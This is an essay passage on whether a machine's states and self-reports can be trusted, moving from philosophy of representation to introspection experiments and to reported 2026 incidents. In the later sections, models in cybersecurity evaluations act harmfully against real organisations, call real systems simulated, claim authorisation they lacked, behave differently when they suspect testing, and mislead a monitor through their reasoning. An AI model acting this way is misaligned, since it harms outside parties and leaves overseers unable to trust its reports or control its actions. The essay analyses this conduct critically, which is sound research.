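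Bickhard starts from action. Suppose a system interacts with its surroundings and ends up in state A or state B, depending on what they are like. This only sorts the surroundings into two kinds. But suppose the system also has a goal, and tries one strategy after A and another after B. It then implicitly treats its surroundings as a place where the chosen strategy will work. If the strategy fails, that counts as an error for the system itself. Bickhard requires that representations could be "wrong from the perspective of the system itself", because otherwise their content exists only for an observer.

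The delivery robot could meet this demand with a small change. Its engineers give it the goal of reaching a door and two ways of dealing with an obstacle. State A makes it wait, since children usually move on, and state B makes it steer round. The cardboard cut-out outside the toy shop produces A. After two minutes the cut-out is still there, so a timer records that waiting has failed, and the robot steers round it. The robot detects that something was wrong without anyone watching.

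The robot can find out by this method only whether waiting works. It has not discovered that the child is made of cardboard, because a real child who stood still reading a comic would have caused the same failure. So on Bickhard's account, A can mean at most "waiting will work here".

The timer could also record a failure when none has occurred. If the timer's signal needs a check, so does that check, and so on without end. Bickhard can reply that the signal doesn't have to represent anything, as long as it changes what the robot does. That stops the regress, but then only an onlooker could spot a false alarm, which is the situation he wanted to avoid.

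### Answering to the world

John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith ask for more than a failure signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland held that genuine intelligence presupposes "a kind of commitment in how one lives", which he was prepared to call love. For example, a scientist whose instruments give a result that her theory rules out can't just move on to the next measurement. She has to check the instruments, repeat the experiment and, if the result stands, eventually give up the theory, because she has committed herself to getting the thing right.

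Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He called what computers do well "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgment, which requires a system to distinguish the world from its own picture of the world and to defer to the world when the two differ. The robot that gives up waiting after two minutes doesn't do this, because it changes its strategy without checking which of its states was wrong. A driver who had waited two minutes for a piece of cardboard would look again, realize the mistake and trust that sort of glimpse less in future.

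This seems too strong as a condition for having content at all, though it describes well what people want from anyone they put in charge of something important. A frog that snaps at a pellet has no commitment to accuracy, yet biologists explain its behaviour by a state that can be mistaken. On theories like Millikan's and Shea's, R can be wrong even if the robot never detects the error and wouldn't care if it did.

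### Prediction error

Many machines already compare what they expected with what happened. If ẑ is the sensor reading that a robot predicts and z is the reading that arrives, the prediction error is

e = z − ẑ

The robot can calculate e without help and change its behaviour when e is large, which seems to be what Bickhard wants. According to a theory called predictive processing, brains do something similar all the time.

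A large e shows that a forecast failed, not that R misrepresents the world. When the smear on the lens makes the robot brake and stand still, nothing in the image moves, so the next reading is easy to predict. The error is then close to zero even though R is wrong. When a real child steps out from behind a van, R is right but the error is large.

Wu's objection that theories of content presuppose a system that already represents things also applies to predictive processing. A thermostat, too, subtracts one number from another. Calling the difference a failed expectation requires a reason to think the first number was about the world, and the subtraction doesn't provide one.

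Prediction error falls even further short of Smith's standard. A robot built only to keep e small could park in front of a blank wall, where its predictions would hardly ever be wrong but it would learn nothing about the street.

Language models also learn from prediction errors, but the training software, not the model, calculates these errors, and they measure only how well the model predicts text. An agent that writes a program, runs it and rewrites it after an error message comes closer to meeting Bickhard's demand, because a failure affects what the agent does next. The agent could still misread the message or explain it away.

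### Minsky's expectation

A machine that uses language can also describe its own situation, but Minsky gave an early reason to be cautious about believing such descriptions in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). He proposed that a person answers questions about the world by consulting an internal model of it, which includes a model of herself. She consults this self-model to say how tall she is, but she has to describe the self-model itself to say what kind of thing she is, so that answer depends on how the self-model is arranged.

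Minsky thought that people's self-models have two loosely connected parts, one for the body and one for goals, meanings and social life, because the two are useful for different problems. Someone describing such a model will say that she has a mind as well as a body, but will get muddled when asked how they are connected. He explained free will similarly. People find that they know no rules for some of their behaviour, and they dislike the idea that either rules or chance controls them, so they add a will to the model but can say almost nothing about what the will contains.

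He expected intelligent machines to be "as confused and as stubborn as are men" about mind, matter, consciousness and free will. The strength of a machine's conviction would be evidence about its model of itself and about nothing else. (Hauser's objection to the Chinese Room, that the operator's sense of not understanding proves little, is similar in spirit.)

Early chatbots were confused about their own minds, as Minsky predicted, but they were not very stubborn. In one exchange in 2024, ChatGPT both affirmed and denied that it understood language. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the exchange is now only of historical interest, but it does point to something missing from Minsky's account. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing about minds, and they also train it to talk about itself in certain ways. Its statements about itself may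 come from either kind of training without drawing on a self-model.

Even when a chatbot correctly calls itself a transformer, it is probably because its training included that sentence. A false statement can be just as fluent. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from the way people explain it.

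### Planting a concept and asking about it

To find out whether a model can report on its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting them there. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity h just before it answered a request to talk about the word, and subtracted the average activity for other words:

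v(dust) = h(dust) − average h(other words)

Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activity while it answered a different question. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

At the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A positive report was therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model falsely reports an injection in 3% of the rest, about the highest rate consistent with none in 100. A report of an injection then raises the chance that there was one from 50% to about 87%, while a report of no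 injection lowers it only to about 45%.

Some of the denials were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. The details in its successful reports are also doubtful. It described concepts as feeling artificial or standing out, but Lindsey says it may have made this up, since the experiment could check only whether a concept had been injected and which one.

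Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. This dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, because a model that keeps writing about bread could work out from its own text that something is wrong. Finally, the model must have an internal representation *of* the state, and not just put the state into words. A model stimulated to produce the word "love" and asked what it was thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having recognised anything beforehand. Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

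Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the record as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model described it as intentional. That answer depended on the injected concept, but it was false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

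### What the reports depend on

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how such reports arise in open models, mainly Gemma3-27B. Some components in the layers just after an injection respond to the disturbance it causes and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers.

Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42% of those that didn't, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. Experiments with another open model suggested that it acquired the ability to detect injections when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training also seems to hide this ability. After researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate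 at one setting rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So when such a model denies having an unusual state, it may be doing so out of habit.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful report detects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activity" and "something is odd" are true in the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activity alone but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original task, often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't distinguish this from an injection.

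Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, which may work differently. They compare the result with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too large. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring the network's states in any richer sense. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises the related problem that models can notice an anomaly without being able to identify the concept behind it.

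A model might also say "yes" more often because an injection disturbs it. Lindsey found no such tendency when Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that other researchers have found one. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers kept the text the same, altered the activity at one of several positions, and asked the model which position, if any, they had altered. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain a correct choice of position. Changing internal components also affected both whether the model reported an alteration and which position it chose, which supports a causal link between the disturbance and the report.

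Other methods have also given mixed results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Singh and colleagues add that it did so better than another model with the same information, but may have done so by simulating its own response rather than inspecting its states. Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. They found that a model's judgments fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted other models' probabilities.

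A state can also affect a model without appearing in its reports, so a lack of reports doesn't show that the state is absent. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state that they associate with pain. It changed the models' behaviour, a probe could read it at the point where the answer was forming, and training could teach a model to name it without error. But no way of asking produced more reports of it than matched controls did, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The state's presence doesn't mean that anything hurt, since "pain" is the researchers' label for a direction in the network.

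### The 2026 incidents

Lindsey's injections put models in a very unnatural situation. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a more realistic test of whether to trust a model's account, and the company changed its answer within weeks.

The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they took harmful actions against real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents. It attributed them largely to Claude's false belief that the real systems it came across were part of the exercise, which Claude held because the prompt had ruled out internet access.

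That account included evidence against this explanation. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 had at one point correctly identified the internet as real, then reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on. It still described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had written that they were in a simulation.

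In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and regretted having made strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. For Mythos 5, the main evidence came from a test that showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

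The two figures aren't quite comparable, because researchers asked the copies directly but counted only what the original model wrote without being asked. The original didn't mention the question in 27% of cases. But in 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, which the copies did in at most 21%. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

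Researchers also stopped the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Later the figure fell almost to zero, although the evidence was no weaker. When the model allowed a small chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then, when questioned, called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic points out that the model's contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what it believed.

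### Words that guide actions and words that don't

If a model harms someone because it thinks it is in a simulation, it should stop when it learns that the person is real. Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence in the record and rerunning the model from that point. Clearer signs that the target was real, placed shortly before the key decision, raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.

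When researchers added a line to tell Mythos 5 outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. It had not responded to evidence that should have led it to the same conclusion, so it is too simple to conclude that the model knew the truth and didn't care.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time if they started its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and never if they started it with a statement that its surroundings were simulated. The statement about its surroundings therefore had a large effect on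 this model's actions.

Opus 4.7 answered that its target was a real company 89% of the time. It said it was authorised 75% of the time, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. Adding signs that the company was real made almost no difference to its actions, but adding notices that forbade access reduced them sharply. Asking only whether the model thought its target was real would have produced an accurate answer but missed its mistake about permission, which explained its behaviour.

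Admissions of error need the same caution as denials. When researchers suggested to the research model that it had been biased, it agreed at least in part every time. But the question encouraged agreement, and Anthropic found that models' answers changed with the wording.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

The models had good reason to suspect they were in a simulation, since they were told so in the prompt and most exercises of this kind are simulated. By the argument about the hologram zebras, a model that knows nine in ten such situations are simulated should start out 90% confident that this one is.

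It should not stay there whatever happens. In terms of odds, the rule for learning from evidence E is

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if simulated) / P(E if real)

Suppose the odds in favour of a simulation start at 9 to 1, and the model then finds three independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 3 to 1, then to even, then to 1 to 3, so the model should be 75% confident that its surroundings are real. The objection that a good simulation would include such signs is sometimes fair. But if the model treats every realistic detail as proof of how good the simulation is, no evidence can change its belief. Cai protected its favourite laws in the same way, with ever more complicated bridges.

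An action isn't acceptable just because it probably won't do harm. Someone who is 95% sure that a gun is a stage prop still shouldn't fire it at a stranger.

Anthropic thinks that training may have encouraged the habit of treating surroundings as simulated. Many training tasks take place in imitation websites and programs, so the assumption is usually right. In a very small share of its training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated.

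The same suspicion makes the models hard to test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had written that the situation was simulated, which this time was true. Researchers can't tell from those runs what the models would do if they were convinced real people were involved. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a model's account depends partly on who it expects to read it.

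### Evidence besides the model's words

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic used one tool that translates this activity into short English explanations, and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of those actions (19%), the first tool produced an explanation that treated the surroundings as real. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, which contained no hedges, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

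These readouts can also be unreliable, because the translating tool is itself a trained network and can produce false descriptions. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. That might reveal a hidden motive, or it might only describe the text, since the model was writing reasons to continue. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weak and still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This preference is understandable but risky when the question is whether the written reasoning and answers are reliable.

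An automated monitor also accepted the story about the simulation. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read them along with the written reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal representation counts as a belief, and warns against relying on any one alone. The standards are for internal states rather than sentences, but they also help show what was wrong with taking Mythos 5's statements as its beliefs.

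| Standard | What it asks | "This is a simulation", from Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is it generally right where the system has the information to be right? | No. Copies of the model read most of the same evidence correctly. |
| Coherence | Does it fit with the system's other commitments? | Poorly. Some answers contradicted one another. |
| Uniformity | Does it work the same way in different contexts? | Poorly. Answers varied with timing, wording and promised privacy. |
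| Use | Does it guide what the system does? | Partly. Indirect evidence changed the words but not the actions, while a plain statement changed both. |

No single row is decisive. People hold false beliefs and contradict themselves. They also explain away unwelcome evidence, which is one reason Anthropic's phrase "biased reasoning" comes so naturally. A better test would be to find an internal state that follows the evidence about whether the machine's surroundings are real, change only that state, and see whether the machine's actions change with it. Even then, the researchers would need to agree on what counts as a belief, and Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about this.

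### What a machine's framing can decide

A machine's framing can settle some matters of convention, such as whether the delivery robot's map measures positions from the robot or from the town hall. But the convention has to be the one the software uses. If the map is labelled in metres but the route planner works in feet, the label is wrong. A machine's words can also show that its account is inconsistent, as they did with Mythos 5.

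A model's report can support a claim about its internal state if researchers know how often it makes such reports when the state is absent. In Lindsey's experiment, a "yes" from Claude Opus 4.1 was good evidence that something unusual had happened inside it, but a "no" was poor evidence that nothing had. There was no comparable check on the model's remarks about how an injection felt. Support for a claim about the outside world depends on whether the model's judgment follows the evidence, and the 79% figure shows that a model can have this ability and fail to use it.

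Whether a system on the other end of a connection belongs to a real company depends on the company, and the model can't make it simulated by saying so. The model's words also can't determine what its states are about. If the delivery robot could talk and insisted that by "child" it meant children, the permutation arguments would apply to that sentence too, and the engineers would still have to look at its training, its sensors and the history of the word. Minsky's warning still applies to the question of whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. A confident yes or no would be evidence about how the robot describes itself.
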